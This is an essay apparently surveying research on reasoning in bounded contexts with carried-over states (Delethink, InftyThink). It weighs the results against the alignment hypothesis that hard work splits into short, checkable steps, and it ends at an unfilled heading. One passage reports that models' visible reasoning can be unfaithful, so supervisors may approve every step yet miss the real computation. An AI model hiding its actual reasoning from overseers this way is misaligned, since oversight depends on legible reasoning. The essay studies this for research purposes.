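# Reasoning in bounded contexts with carried-over summaries, and what it shows about short-step decomposition

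## Why long reasoning tests the idea of short steps

A language model that reasons before it answers normally keeps everything it has written in view until it is done. Since 2025, several research groups have built methods in which the model instead reasons in chunks of a few thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a chunk is full, the model discards most of it and continues from the question plus a short text, which may be the end of the old chunk or a summary of it. The groups developed this bounded-context reasoning mainly to make long reasoning less expensive, but the results also bear on whether hard intellectual work can be cut into short steps that each need little knowledge of the whole. That is an older question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

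### The hypothesis

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano based Iterated Distillation and Amplification, his proposal for training advanced AI, on the assumption that long reasoning can be broken into short steps. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to test this assumption in a project called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, the project's main page, asks whether people who do not know the big picture can solve difficult problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions".

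Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person can look up a few facts and weigh them, but someone who has never studied physics couldn't answer a question about supersymmetry, because 15 minutes is too short to learn the field. In the next step, the person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each and whose answers come back immediately. If every copy has 100 assistants with the same time limit, there are 10,100 workers below the first person, and more layers can be added. The hypothesis of short-step decomposition is that a large enough arrangement of this kind could do work that takes a single expert months. Ought left open which tasks, if any, it couldn't do.

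Alignment researchers hoped for this because short steps are easier to check. A supervisor who cannot judge a finished proof may still be able to judge one inference in it, and people can demonstrate small steps for a model to imitate even when they cannot do the whole task. Ought's 2022 primer *Factored Cognition* contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps, with outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end on final results.

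### What a reasoning model keeps in view

Reasoning models came out of the outcome-based approach. They look like evidence against the hypothesis because of how they read.

A language model produces text one token at a time. Its context is the text it can read while producing the next token, and its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. In ordinary use, every new token of reasoning stays in the context. The model reads the context through a mechanism called attention. For each token in the context, it computes and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it computes another list, the query, compares it with every stored key, and converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. Many components, called attention heads,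 do this in parallel in every layer, each with its own weights.

The KV cache, which stores keys and values, grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models write chains of thought tens of thousands of tokens long on hard problems. At that length, the cache seriously strains memory.

Developers get models to reason at such length through reinforcement learning on checked answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes a massive step in performance from the end of 2024 that came with models of this type. The reward depends only on the final answer, and nobody shows the model how to divide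 the work or requires it to do so.

### From what a model can read to what it needs

The systems that made the great advance on hard problems did it with one unbroken train of thought. Each token in it depends on all the earlier ones (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025, *Thought Anchors*). If hard thinking could be divided into short steps, one might expect the best systems to look more like Ought's large group of assistants.

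The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the model needed to read everything it could read. The whole past is in the context because the standard set-up keeps it there. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, observe that researchers usually leave this design choice unstated. A trace of 30,000 tokens might be a single dense argument or a hundred short steps that happen to be in the same context.

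There is decent evidence that much of a long reasoning trace goes unused. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5, where the working behind the sum 126 no longer matters once the model has that sum. They also measured attention in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a competition problem, and found that it fell mostly on the question and the latest tokens, with little in between.

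Deleting cached tokens is a more direct test than measuring weights. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and it scored 93.9% with the full cache. When they limited the cache to about a quarter of a typical trace, keeping the question and the most recent tokens, the model still scored 84.3%. When they kept only recent tokens and dropped the question, accuracy fell to 24.6%. They attribute this to the question appearing only once, whereas the model keeps restating the intermediate results it still needs.

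Accuracy falls more on harder problems. In *Back from the Future* (2026), a sliding cache of 4,096 tokens cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on 90 competition problems from 50.0% to 26.7%. In *AbridgeKV* (2026), keeping only 128 of every 512 cache entries in each finished block of text lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points on 60 problems of similar difficulty. Some of this loss may come from models reaching their token limit before they answer. Qwen3-8B had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and even with nothing deleted it reached no answer on 46% of the problems. *AbridgeKV* also reports that a stronger deletion method made the model write 40 to 69% more tokens, and a model that has to redo lost work will reach its limit sooner. But having to redo work also suggests that the deletion removed something useful.

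It is also hard to tell in advance what will be useful. *AvoKV-E* (2026) documents cache entries that receive little attention at first but a great deal much later. Bogdan and colleagues found that a few sentences, typically ones where the model makes a plan or backtracks, have a disproportionate influence on what follows. Most likely, only a small, scattered part of a trace is essential. Even with a long context, the model may not use that part. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) shows that attention to a key insight weakens when neutral filler text separates it from the answer.

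Deleting cache entries also restricts the model less than it seems to. The model computed the remaining keys and values while older text was still visible, so they can hold information from that text. Muennighoff and colleagues put the reach of a W-token window in a model with L layers at W × L tokens in theory, but closer to 1.5 × W in practice. A stricter test deletes the older text itself and has the model recompute the keys and values from what remains.

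### The general scheme

Bounded-context reasoning applies this stricter test. Let q be the question and s(t−1) the carried-over state that the model receives at the start of chunk t. Then:

- the model reads q and s(t−1) and writes reasoning y(t), of at most n tokens;
- an update rule turns the material in view into a new state s(t), of at most m tokens;
- the context resets, and chunk t+1 begins from q and s(t).

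The first state, s(0), is empty, and the process stops when the model gives an answer or reaches its thinking budget, the limit on total reasoning tokens across all chunks. The context never exceeds the length of q plus m + n tokens, however long the process runs. With n at 4,000, eight chunks allow 32,000 tokens of reasoning, but the context holds only a fraction of them at a time.

Methods differ mainly in the update rule. Delethink (Aghajohari and colleagues) copies the tail of the chunk, while others have a model write a summary. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gives a criterion for a good state that applies to both. The model should assign nearly the same probabilities to possible continuations whether it reads the state or the full history. A process with this property is Markovian, meaning its future depends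 on its past only through its present state.

In a small invented example, the task is to compute 17² + 23² + 38² and check whether 7 divides the result. Each chunk has room to compute one square.

| Chunk | The model reads | The model writes | Carried-over state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | 17 × 17 = 170 + 119 = 289 | "17² done, total 289. Next 23²." |
| 2 | The question and the state from chunk 1 | 23 × 23 = 460 + 69 = 529; 289 + 529 = 818 | "17² and 23² done, total 818. Next 38², then divide by 7." |
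| 3 | The question and the state from chunk 2 | 38 × 38 = 1,140 + 304 = 1,444; 818 + 1,444 = 2,262; 7 × 323 = 2,261 | None: the answer is 2,262, and 7 does not divide it |

In chunk 3 the model cannot see how 17² came to 289 and doesn't need to, but it does need 818 to be right. If it had written 279 in chunk 1, a model that could see the full trace might have caught the mistake on rereading. In chunk 3, the model could fix it only by starting again from the question. The content of a state matters as well as its length. A state containing only the number 818, with no record of which squares it covers, would be shorter but almost useless.

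### Three meanings of "short step"

All three chunks in the table are short steps in the sense of *bounded reading*, meaning that the model does each one after reading a limited amount of text. The alignment proposals never settled what the limit should be. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the human worker in one version of Christiano's scheme has between 15 minutes and a day to process the input, while low-bandwidth versions allow far less, perhaps a sentence or two. At 250 words a minute, 15 minutes of reading covers just under 4,000 words, or about 5,000 tokens. That is close to the experiments' chunk sizes of 4,096 tokens for Cao and Xie's summaries and about 8,000 for Delethink, though a limit of a day would be much less restrictive.

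*Independence between steps* is a stricter requirement. A worker can do a context-free step from a self-contained instruction, knowing nothing else about the larger task. "What is 23 × 23?" is such a step, but chunk 2 is not, because the model has the whole question, a running total and a plan. This sum can be split into independent pieces because no square depends on another. A search for a proof is harder to split this way, because what to try next depends on what has failed and why. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a language model answer sub-questions in separate contexts, which is much closer to Ought's idea than carrying a state from chunk to chunk.

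The safety argument also requires that an outsider can understand the steps. A 4,000-token state written in private shorthand would satisfy bounded reading but be useless to a supervisor. Writing the steps in plain English is no guarantee either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes work from computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. It also reports a 2024 finding from New York University that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. In such cases, a supervisor could approve every visible step and miss the computation that produced the answer.

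Bounded-context experiments directly test only the first of these conditions, bounded reading. Their steps are not independent, because the model sees the full question in every chunk, and the experiments rarely involve an outside reader.

### Benchmarks and averages

Most of the evidence comes from tests that a program can mark. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 problems a year over two papers, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is a similar and generally harder contest. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be difficult for anyone outside the field. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems, and a solution counts only if the code passes the tests.

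Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore average accuracy over repeated attempts. A score labelled avg@16 is the share of correct answers over 16 attempts at every problem; Muennighoff and colleagues use 64. Averaging removes much of the sampling noise, but the test is still small, and one AIME problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. On sets of 60 contest problems, Wang and colleagues found that scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a gap of a point or two between methods means little unless the scores are averaged over many runs.

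The most careful comparisons also use models that are small by current standards, often 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

### What each result would mean

If the same model with the same thinking budget is equally accurate under both arrangements, the natural conclusion is that the discarded text was unnecessary, at least for those problems and that size of state.

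That conclusion may be too generous, because a long context can itself reduce accuracy. Cao and Xie gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model lists of 64 unrelated multiplications to do in order. In a single context, it got 46.9% of them right, and under 5% of the last few. When they cut the trace every 2,048 tokens and carried over only the last 256, it got 74.0% right. With a rule-written note of which problems were done, it got 87.5%. The earlier multiplications could not help with the later ones, so keeping the full history only hurt. On real problems, a reset might lose useful text but also remove the harm of a long context, and the two effects could cancel out. Equal accuracy would then show that bounded contexts are a sound way to run the model, but not that the lost text was worthless.

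A fixed loss, say three points on easy and hard problems alike, would suggest that the procedure itself causes the loss. The model may spend tokens finding its place after a reset, or it may never have practiced resuming from a carried-over state. Further training might remove such a loss, and it would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

A loss that grows with difficulty is more serious, but it may arise only because harder problems take more chunks and so more handovers, which needs ruling out. If each handover has a 2% chance of losing something vital, a solution in three chunks keeps everything vital through its two handovers 96% of the time, while one in twenty chunks does so through its nineteen only 68% of the time. Better-written states would reduce this kind of loss without a change to the size limit m. If hard problems instead require more information from earlier chunks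 than m tokens can hold, only a larger state will help. A state that has to keep growing with the difficulty of the problem would be the strongest evidence against short steps.

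## Keeping only the last part of the reasoning: Delethink

Delethink uses the crudest update rule, which copies the end of a full chunk into the next one and discards the rest. Aghajohari and colleagues, all affiliated with the Mila institute in Montreal, published it in October 2025, and a revised version followed at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The method has no summarizer and no rule for picking out important sentences, so whatever the model wrote last becomes its state, useful or not. Delethink is therefore a fairly clean test of how much a model needs its older reasoning, because clever selection can't explain the results.

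### The procedure

Three numbers define a run. C is the most reasoning text the context may hold, m is the length of the tail that passes to the next chunk, and I is the limit on the number of chunks. A program then does the following for each question:

- It gives the model the question and lets it reason for up to C tokens. If the model finishes within that space, the run ends like any ordinary run.
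- If not, the program attaches the first 100 tokens of the reasoning to the question for good.
- It clears the context and starts a new one from the question, those 100 tokens and the last m tokens of reasoning.
- The model carries on from there and writes up to C − m new tokens.
- The program repeats the last two steps until the model gives an answer or has used all I chunks.

The 100 opening tokens stay because they may contain a plan, which is the kind of sentence that Bogdan and colleagues found so influential.

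The model has to reread the tail after every reset, but this takes little time because it processes existing text much faster than it writes new text.

The first chunk contributes C tokens of reasoning and each later one contributes C − m, so the thinking budget is C + (I − 1)(C − m). In the main experiments, C is 8K (K is 1,024 tokens), m is 4K and I is 5, so the budget is 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K. Raising I to 23 increases the budget to 8K + 22 × 4K = 96K without enlarging the context.

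With these settings, every chunk after the first writes 4K new tokens, and exactly those 4K pass to the next chunk. The model can therefore see each token for only another 4K to 8K tokens. If it needs a result for longer, it has to write it down again. The carried-over text is still long. Aghajohari and colleagues put 8K tokens at nearly 20 textbook pages, so the model starts each new chunk with about ten pages of its own notes.

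Each chunk also starts with the whole question. In VentureBeat's *New Markovian Thinking technique unlocks a path to million token AI*, co-author Amirhossein Kazemnejad explains that the method does not change the prompt, including any documents in it. Delethink limits how much of its own reasoning the model can reread, so if a task came with 100,000 tokens of source material, every chunk would include all of them.

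### One reward for every chunk

Delethink can run on any unmodified reasoning model, but Aghajohari and colleagues also used it during reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model produces eight complete traces of up to five chunks each. A trace earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the correct answer within the budget and 0 otherwise. The individual chunks and the states passed between them get no separate scores.

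To turn rewards into a training signal, the method compares each trace with the other seven on the same question. A trace's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of the eight traces are correct, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct trace has an advantage of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a trace by an amount that depends on the trace's advantage.

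This works across chunks because the probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its chunks, each given the prompt it started from. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log π(trace) = log π(y₁ | x₁) + log π(y₂ | x₂) + … + log π(y_L | x_L)

Here x is what the model reads at the start of a chunk, y is what it writes, and L is the number of chunks. The optimizer updates the model using the gradient of the sum, weighted by the advantage. A sentence in chunk 2 gets the same weight as the final answer in chunk 5. The method divides the total by the length of the trace so that long traces don't dominate, and it limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability.

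If the tail of a chunk lacks a number the model needs later, the trace will usually fail, and training will make that chunk less likely. Training will make repeating the number more likely if the model happened to repeat it in time to be kept in the tail. The signal is very coarse because training also reinforces the detours in a correct trace, so it takes a great many traces to distinguish the useful habit from the accidents. The main run had 1,000 training steps with 128 questions each, or roughly a million traces.

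Kazemnejad told VentureBeat that training forces the model to carry forward what matters for the task. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The ICLR version shows extracts from two traces around chunk boundaries, and both read like ordinary thinking aloud. In one, the model writes that its work is getting tangled and restates its starting equation. Restating the equation helps when only the tail is carried forward, but models also write like this without such training.

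### Why the cost grows in a straight line

When a model writes its thousandth token, attention compares that token with the 999 before it. Over a trace of N tokens in a single context, the comparisons add up to about N²/2, so a trace ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

In Delethink, each chunk needs no more than about C²/2 comparisons, including those for rereading the tail. A trace of N tokens takes about N/(C − m) chunks, so the total is N × C²/(2(C − m)). When m is half of C, the total is N × C. Since C is fixed, ten times as much thinking now needs only ten times as many comparisons. Cutting the tail from a half to a quarter of C reduces the number of comparisons by a third, and doubling both C and m doubles it.

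By this count Delethink should use less compute from 2C tokens on, which is 16K in the main set-up, and about 60 times less at a million. The real reduction is smaller because attention is only part of the computation. Every token also passes through the model's dense layers, which takes a fixed amount of compute per token, and Delethink sends most tokens through twice, once when the model writes them and once when it rereads them. With the dense layers included, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that Delethink starts to use less compute at roughly 30K tokens and uses 17 times less at one million.

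The main experiment's 24K budget is below the crossover, so Delethink needed slightly more arithmetic than the ordinary method. It was still faster, because memory also limits speed. Longer traces have larger KV caches, so fewer traces fit on a chip at once. Even for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, the cache of a single million-token trace fills an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that the team used. During training, Delethink generated 8,500 tokens per second on each chip, against 6,000 for single-context reasoning, which is the source of the ICLR abstract's figure of 40% faster reasoning. A complete training step was only 13% shorter, at 215 seconds instead of 248.5, partly because updating the model took longer with Delethink.

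The savings become large when traces are long. For an average thinking length of 96K tokens, the team estimates that training would take 27 H100-months with a single context and 7 with Delethink (an H100-month is one chip running for a month). They based these figures on the time individual steps took at assumed lengths, because they could not afford to run the single-context version to the end.

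### Training a small model

Aghajohari and colleagues trained only one model, R1-Distill 1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by teaching a small model to imitate the reasoning traces of its much larger R1. The training set, DeepScaleR, has about 40,000 competition math problems with known answers. They trained one copy of the model with Delethink on a budget of 24K tokens, a second with the same budget in a single context, and a third in a single context with only 8K tokens.

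The comparison is careful in several ways. The team tuned the training settings on the single-context baseline and then reused them for Delethink, so any advantage from tuning went to the baseline. They sampled 256 answers per problem, which brought the noise from random sampling below 0.4 points, though that figure doesn't include variation between training runs or in which 30 problems are on the exam. They also picked each run's best checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, so AIME 2025 and HMMT are the cleaner tests.

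Delethink scored higher than the 24K baseline on all three contests. The paper shows the scores mainly in charts, but *More Affordable Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the AIME 2025 results as 31% for Delethink and 29% for the baseline, a difference of less than one problem. On GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, which have little in common with the training problems, Delethink scored about the same as the baseline, or at most slightly higher.

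The 8K baseline ended 5.5 points below Delethink, although its context was just as large. So the later chunks let the trained model solve problems that it doesn't solve in the first chunk. Some of this benefit might come from starting over after a failed attempt, which needs little from the carried-over state, but accuracy alone can't show how much.

The gap widened when the models thought for longer than they had in training. *More Affordable Reasoning* reports that, with 128K tokens, Delethink scored 35% on AIME 2025 and the baseline, which had stopped improving near its training limit, scored 30%. The paper also reports that the Delethink model needed up to 140K tokens to solve some problems, nearly six times its training budget.

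They then raised the limit to 23 chunks and trained the Delethink model for 150 more steps with a budget of 96K tokens on OpenMath, a harder set of problems. The model reached 49% on AIME 2024 with an average of 36K tokens per solution, and its solutions on AIME 2025 averaged 42K. It matched or beat the earlier checkpoint with a 128K-token thinking budget. There is no single-context run to compare it with, and the team changed the problems along with the budget, so the result doesn't show how much the longer budget contributed. It does show that training remains stable when a trace passes through many resets.

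### Models that had never practiced

Delethink already performed as well as single-context reasoning at the start of training, before the model had any experience of resets. This surprised the team, because a model that has learned to reason with everything in view could be expected to do worse when most of its work is deleted every few thousand tokens. The result may matter more for the short-step hypothesis than the training run does.

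The ICLR version includes a table for three R1-Distill models without further training. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy in a single context, followed by the percent accuracy with Delethink.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.2 → 37.6 | 24.2 → 29.7 | 33.7 → 34.6 | 18.8 → 19.9 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 53.1 → 64.8 | 39.3 → 47.5 | 49.5 → 50.1 | 38.2 → 40.1 |
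| R1-Distill 14B | 68.9 → 72.6 | 52.9 → 52.5 | 59.1 → 57.5 | 51.7 → not given |

The large gains on AIME need careful interpretation because the token budgets differ. The single-context runs stopped at 32K tokens, while Aghajohari and colleagues say the smallest model's nine-point gain came with up to 128K tokens of thinking. The table therefore compares each arrangement at a length that suits it. The gains also shrink at 14B, where Delethink is slightly behind on two of the three benchmarks with complete figures.

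One of those deficits is absent from the 2025 version, where the 14B model scored 55.6% on GPQA-Diamond in a single context and 57.5% with Delethink. In the ICLR version, the single-context score is 59.1% and the Delethink score is unchanged, which turns Delethink's 1.9-point lead into a 1.6-point deficit. The 2025 version also gave this model a LiveCodeBench score of 52.2% with Delethink, but the later table leaves that cell empty. These changes are small, but a two-point difference in this table evidently depends on details of the evaluation.

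The team could not afford to train larger models, so it tested two without further training: OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 30B-A3B. With chunks of 16K and states of 8K, Qwen3 matched its single-context accuracy and GPT-OSS came close. With chunks of 8K, both were less accurate than with a single context. On large crosswords, where the model has to remember a half-filled grid, both were less accurate even with the larger chunks.

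The two arrangements could be equally accurate but solve different problems, so Aghajohari and colleagues also compared which problems each one solved, using the majority answer over repeated attempts. The sets were almost identical on the two AIME exams but differed on GPQA-Diamond. According to the ICLR version, Qwen3 solved 121 GPQA-Diamond problems both ways, 18 only in a single context and 18 only with Delethink, so 36 of the 157 problems it solved at all were solved in only one arrangement.

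The resets may lose something that certain problems need and help with certain others, but chance could produce much of the same pattern. On a four-way multiple-choice test, many majorities are narrow, and a second round of attempts under identical conditions would reverse some of them. Running the single-context version twice and counting the problems whose majority reverses would show how much chance contributes, but neither version of the paper gives such a count.

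### How small the chunks and the state can get

If reasoning divides into short steps, accuracy should hold up as the chunks shrink, at least down to the natural size of a step. The team also trained R1-Distill 1.5B with chunks of 4K and 2K, keeping the state at half the chunk size and the budget at 24K. The budget formula allows up to 11 chunks at 4K and 23 at 2K. The 4K model did almost as well as the 8K one. The 2K model started much lower and stayed lower throughout, though it improved.

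Without training, the R1-Distill models almost never finished within the budget at 2K, and their traces grew far longer than with 4K or 8K. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this to position. A model tracks where each token stands in its context, and a context that never exceeds 2K tokens looks like the beginning of a solution, when it would be too early to stop. The models may also have kept losing track of earlier steps and starting over, since a long algebraic derivation would not fit in the last 1K to 2K tokens, which were all they could see. The two explanations predict much the same behaviour, and the experiment does not separate them.

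In another test, the team kept the chunk size at 8K tokens and varied the state from 1K to 7K. Larger states leave less room for new text in each chunk, so the team raised the number of chunks from 6 to 37 to keep the total budget at about 44K. State size made almost no difference to the accuracy of the R1-Distill models.

Qwen3's accuracy, by contrast, rose with the size of the state on both AIME exams and on LiveCodeBench, though not on GPQA-Diamond, where its traces are much shorter. R1-Distill 7B also gained from larger states on most benchmarks once the chunks shrank to 4K.

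This result is mixed for short-step decomposition. Qwen3 is much the stronger reasoner of the two models, but it needs more of its earlier reasoning carried over. If that held in general, the state would have to grow as reasoning improved. However, Qwen3 also has a native context of 256K tokens, and the team suspects that it learned to rely on a long history. A model that can always access its earlier reasoning doesn't need to repeat intermediate results, so the last part of its reasoning makes a poor state. Training with resets could change this, but the team lacked the resources to try it on a model of this size.

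### How much of the parity is real

According to the 2025 abstract, Delethink matches or surpasses ordinary training. In the ICLR abstract, Aghajohari and colleagues claim "the same benchmark performance", which suits a two-point lead on AIME better. They also claim that models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters lose no performance without further training. This overstates their results, because the 14B model lost a little on two benchmarks and Qwen3 needed 16K chunks to keep up. GPT-OSS 120B, which fell slightly short of its single-context accuracy, was in the 2025 abstract but appears only in an appendix in the ICLR version.

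A test on the 24K baseline raises a more serious difficulty. This checkpoint had done all its training in a single context. When the team ran it in 8K chunks, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by nearly 4 points, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement learning. It can't have learned to write a good state, because its training never removed any of its context.

Aghajohari and colleagues call their explanation the "infinite budget illusion". During training, this model got no reward for traces longer than 24K tokens, so it learned to finish before then. With 8K chunks, its context never gets near that length. It seems to have plenty of room left, so it keeps working on problems it would otherwise have abandoned or rushed. Aghajohari and colleagues write that the effect vanishes with 16K chunks, but according to their chart's caption, accuracy still rises at 16K, though by less.

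This accounts for most of Delethink's lead at long budgets. On AIME 2025 with 128K tokens, the Delethink model scored 35% and the baseline 30%. Running the baseline in chunks would add four points, bringing it to about 34%. That leaves only about one point to attribute to whatever the Delethink model learned about carrying its work across resets.

Extra length alone does not explain the gain. The team also tried budget forcing, where a program cuts off the model's final answer, adds the word "Wait" and makes it continue. On AIME 2024, this lengthened the traces of R1-Distill 1.5B from about 17K to 25K tokens, and accuracy fell steadily. In one example, the model kept the correct answer, 113, through two forced continuations, but the third led it to reopen settled steps and answer 15. Budget forcing disturbs traces that are already complete, while chunking probably helps most with unfinished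 ones, which can still benefit from more reasoning.

The illusion could affect the comparison at 24K too. Aghajohari and colleagues found that more of the longest correct traces came from Delethink than from the baseline, as we would expect if the baseline rushes near its limit. Delethink training does discourage long traces somewhat, since traces that run out of chunks get no reward, and the failed ones grew shorter over time. But the carried-over text doesn't include a chunk count, and every context from the second chunk on has the same shape, so the model cannot directly detect whether it is in its third chunk or its fifth.

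The short context may also help in itself. Developers often do much of a model's early training on texts of around 8K tokens, and the team speculates that models reason better at that length. Persistence and the short context could each improve results enough to hide any harm from deleting text.

The Qwen3 results avoid part of this problem. Qwen3's native context is so large that the single-context run was in no danger of running out of room, so the illusion can explain less of the result. With 16K chunks, Qwen3 still matched its single-context accuracy. However, AIME 2024 can hardly reveal a difference, because Qwen3 solves 28 of the 30 problems by majority vote under both arrangements. On GPQA-Diamond, many of its traces are short enough that resets may seldom occur. LiveCodeBench is the most informative of the four benchmarks here, because the traces are long and the scores leave room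 for a loss. Qwen3 did as well with chunks as with a single context there too.

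## Writing a summary at each break: InftyThink and InftyThink+

InftyThink carries over a summary of all the reasoning so far, which the model writes just before each reset, whereas Delethink copies the end of each chunk. Yan, Shen and colleagues at Zhejiang University, Peking University and Meituan introduced the method in *InftyThink* (March 2025), seven months before Delethink. An expanded version appeared at ICLR in 2026.

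### Teaching a model to stop and summarize

Reasoning models don't normally pause every few thousand tokens to sum up, so they have to learn it from examples. Yan and colleagues made theirs from OpenR1-Math, a collection of 220,000 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on mathematics problems:

- A program splits each trace at the ends of sentences or paragraphs and joins the pieces, in order, into segments of at most 4,096 tokens.
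- For every segment except the last, another model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads the whole trace up to that point and lists the key steps and intermediate conclusions.
- The program then turns a trace of n segments into n training examples.

| Example | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| First | The question | Segment 1 and summary 1 |
| Any in between (number i) | The question and summary i − 1 | Segment i and summary i |
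| Last | The question and summary n − 1 | Segment n and the final answer |

This produced 333,000 examples, or about 1.5 per trace. The average is low because 54% of the traces are under 4K tokens and were left whole, as examples of ordinary reasoning without a summary. Yan and colleagues trained five base models to imitate these examples, and trained a second copy of each on the uncut traces as a baseline.

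When answering a question, the trained model determines when each round ends. If it ends a round with a summary, a program clears the context and starts a new round with only the question and that summary. The process stops when the model gives an answer. Each round is limited to 8,192 tokens, and the ICLR version allows ten rounds. The summaries in its worked examples are 274 to 377 tokens long, less than a tenth of Delethink's 4K tail.

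### What a summary passes on

One of those worked examples is a problem from AIME 2024. Aya walks 9 kilometres and spends t minutes in a coffee shop. At s km/h the outing takes 4 hours, and at s + 2 km/h it takes 2 hours and 24 minutes. The goal is to find how long it takes at s + ½ km/h. Subtracting the two times gives 9/s − 9/(s + 2) = 1.6 hours, so s(s + 2) = 11.25 and s = 2.5. At 2.5 km/h the walk takes 3.6 hours, which leaves 24 minutes for coffee. At 3 km/h the outing takes 3 hours and 24 minutes, or 204 minutes.

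The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B found both s and t in its first round. It also worked through the equations a second way, mixed up hours and minutes, and got s(s + 2) = 0.1875. It listed both results in its summary and noted that the correct method was still unclear. In the second round, the model wrongly concluded that the answer had to be 144 minutes, and the next summary included this error. It reached 204 only in the fourth round, after about 15,000 tokens of thinking. The baseline model used about 13,000 tokens to get the same answer.

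After the first round, the state contained everything the model needed for the last line of arithmetic, but not the working that would have shown which of the two results to trust. In another example, the model concluded in its first summary that a solvable problem had no solution, then recovered in the next round by going back to the question.

### Results by model

The table gives percent accuracy from the first version of the paper. Each cell shows the baseline followed by InftyThink.

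| Base model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.6 → 80.8 | 12.9 → 22.1 | 22.8 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88.9 → 91.7 | 26.5 → 40.0 | 41.8 → 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 → 82.6 | 20.8 → 32.5 | 38.5 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.8 → 93.1 | 49.0 → 51.5 | 57.0 → 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.9 → 96.0 | 55.6 → 62.5 | 64.1 → 65.6 |

In the ICLR version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 32.9% on AIME 2024 with the baseline and 44.0% with InftyThink. Yan and colleagues trained each version three times, and neither score varied by more than 0.7 points, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the gain.

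The choice of exam might explain much of it. On AIME 2025, the same 7B model scored 36.9% as a baseline and 36.3% with InftyThink. Qwen2.5-14B gained 7.5 points on that exam, compared with only 2.5 on the 2024 exam. An 11-point gain on one exam amounts to only about three more problems solved. On Math Odyssey, a larger set of competition problems, the 14B model's score fell slightly, from 75.8% to 75.2%.

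### Extra examples and cut-off traces

InftyThink was trained on 333,000 examples and the baseline on 220,000, but both sets contain the same reasoning, and only the summaries are extra. The number of training steps differed by less than 5%. For the 1.5B model, Yan and colleagues also matched the number of examples. When they cut InftyThink's set to 220,000, its AIME 2024 score stayed at 26.0%. When they repeated baseline examples to reach 333,000, the baseline's score fell from 16.0% to 14.4%.

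The difference in length limits is a better objection. In the first version, the baseline had to finish within 16,384 tokens, while InftyThink could run for 50 rounds of up to 8,192. The ICLR version limits the baseline to 32,768 tokens and InftyThink to ten rounds, which still allows InftyThink two and a half times as many tokens. Not every baseline seems to have had the higher limit, because the 1.5B baseline scores in the ablations are identical to the ones Yan and colleagues list elsewhere for a 16K limit.

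At 16K, 32% of that model's AIME 2024 attempts hit the length limit, compared with 6% at 32K. Accuracy rose from 16.0% to 18.8%, still below InftyThink's 26.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, no attempts hit the limit at 32K, yet the baseline reached only 28.3%, compared with InftyThink's 35.9%. Cut-off traces therefore account for roughly a quarter of the gap on AIME and a fifth on GPQA-Diamond.

More of InftyThink's advantage may come from the base models' short context window. The Qwen2.5-Math models have a window of 4K tokens, so the baseline had to learn to reason at lengths the model had never handled, while InftyThink stayed close to familiar lengths. Yan and colleagues stretched the 7B model's position encoding, which represents where each token is in the sequence, to cover 32K tokens. The baseline then rose from 43.9% to 48.3% on GPQA-Diamond, closing about half the gap to InftyThink's 53.0%,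 and nearly matched InftyThink on MATH500, but it fell by two points on AIME 2024.

This would explain why the 14B and 32B models, which have longer contexts, gained less. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the pattern, because it gained nearly 12 points on AIME 2024 even though Meta built it for contexts of 128K tokens. But the baselines for the two math models were poor at using a long context, so their losses to InftyThink are weak evidence about whether the text it discards would have helped a model that could use it well.

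### What the summary has to cover

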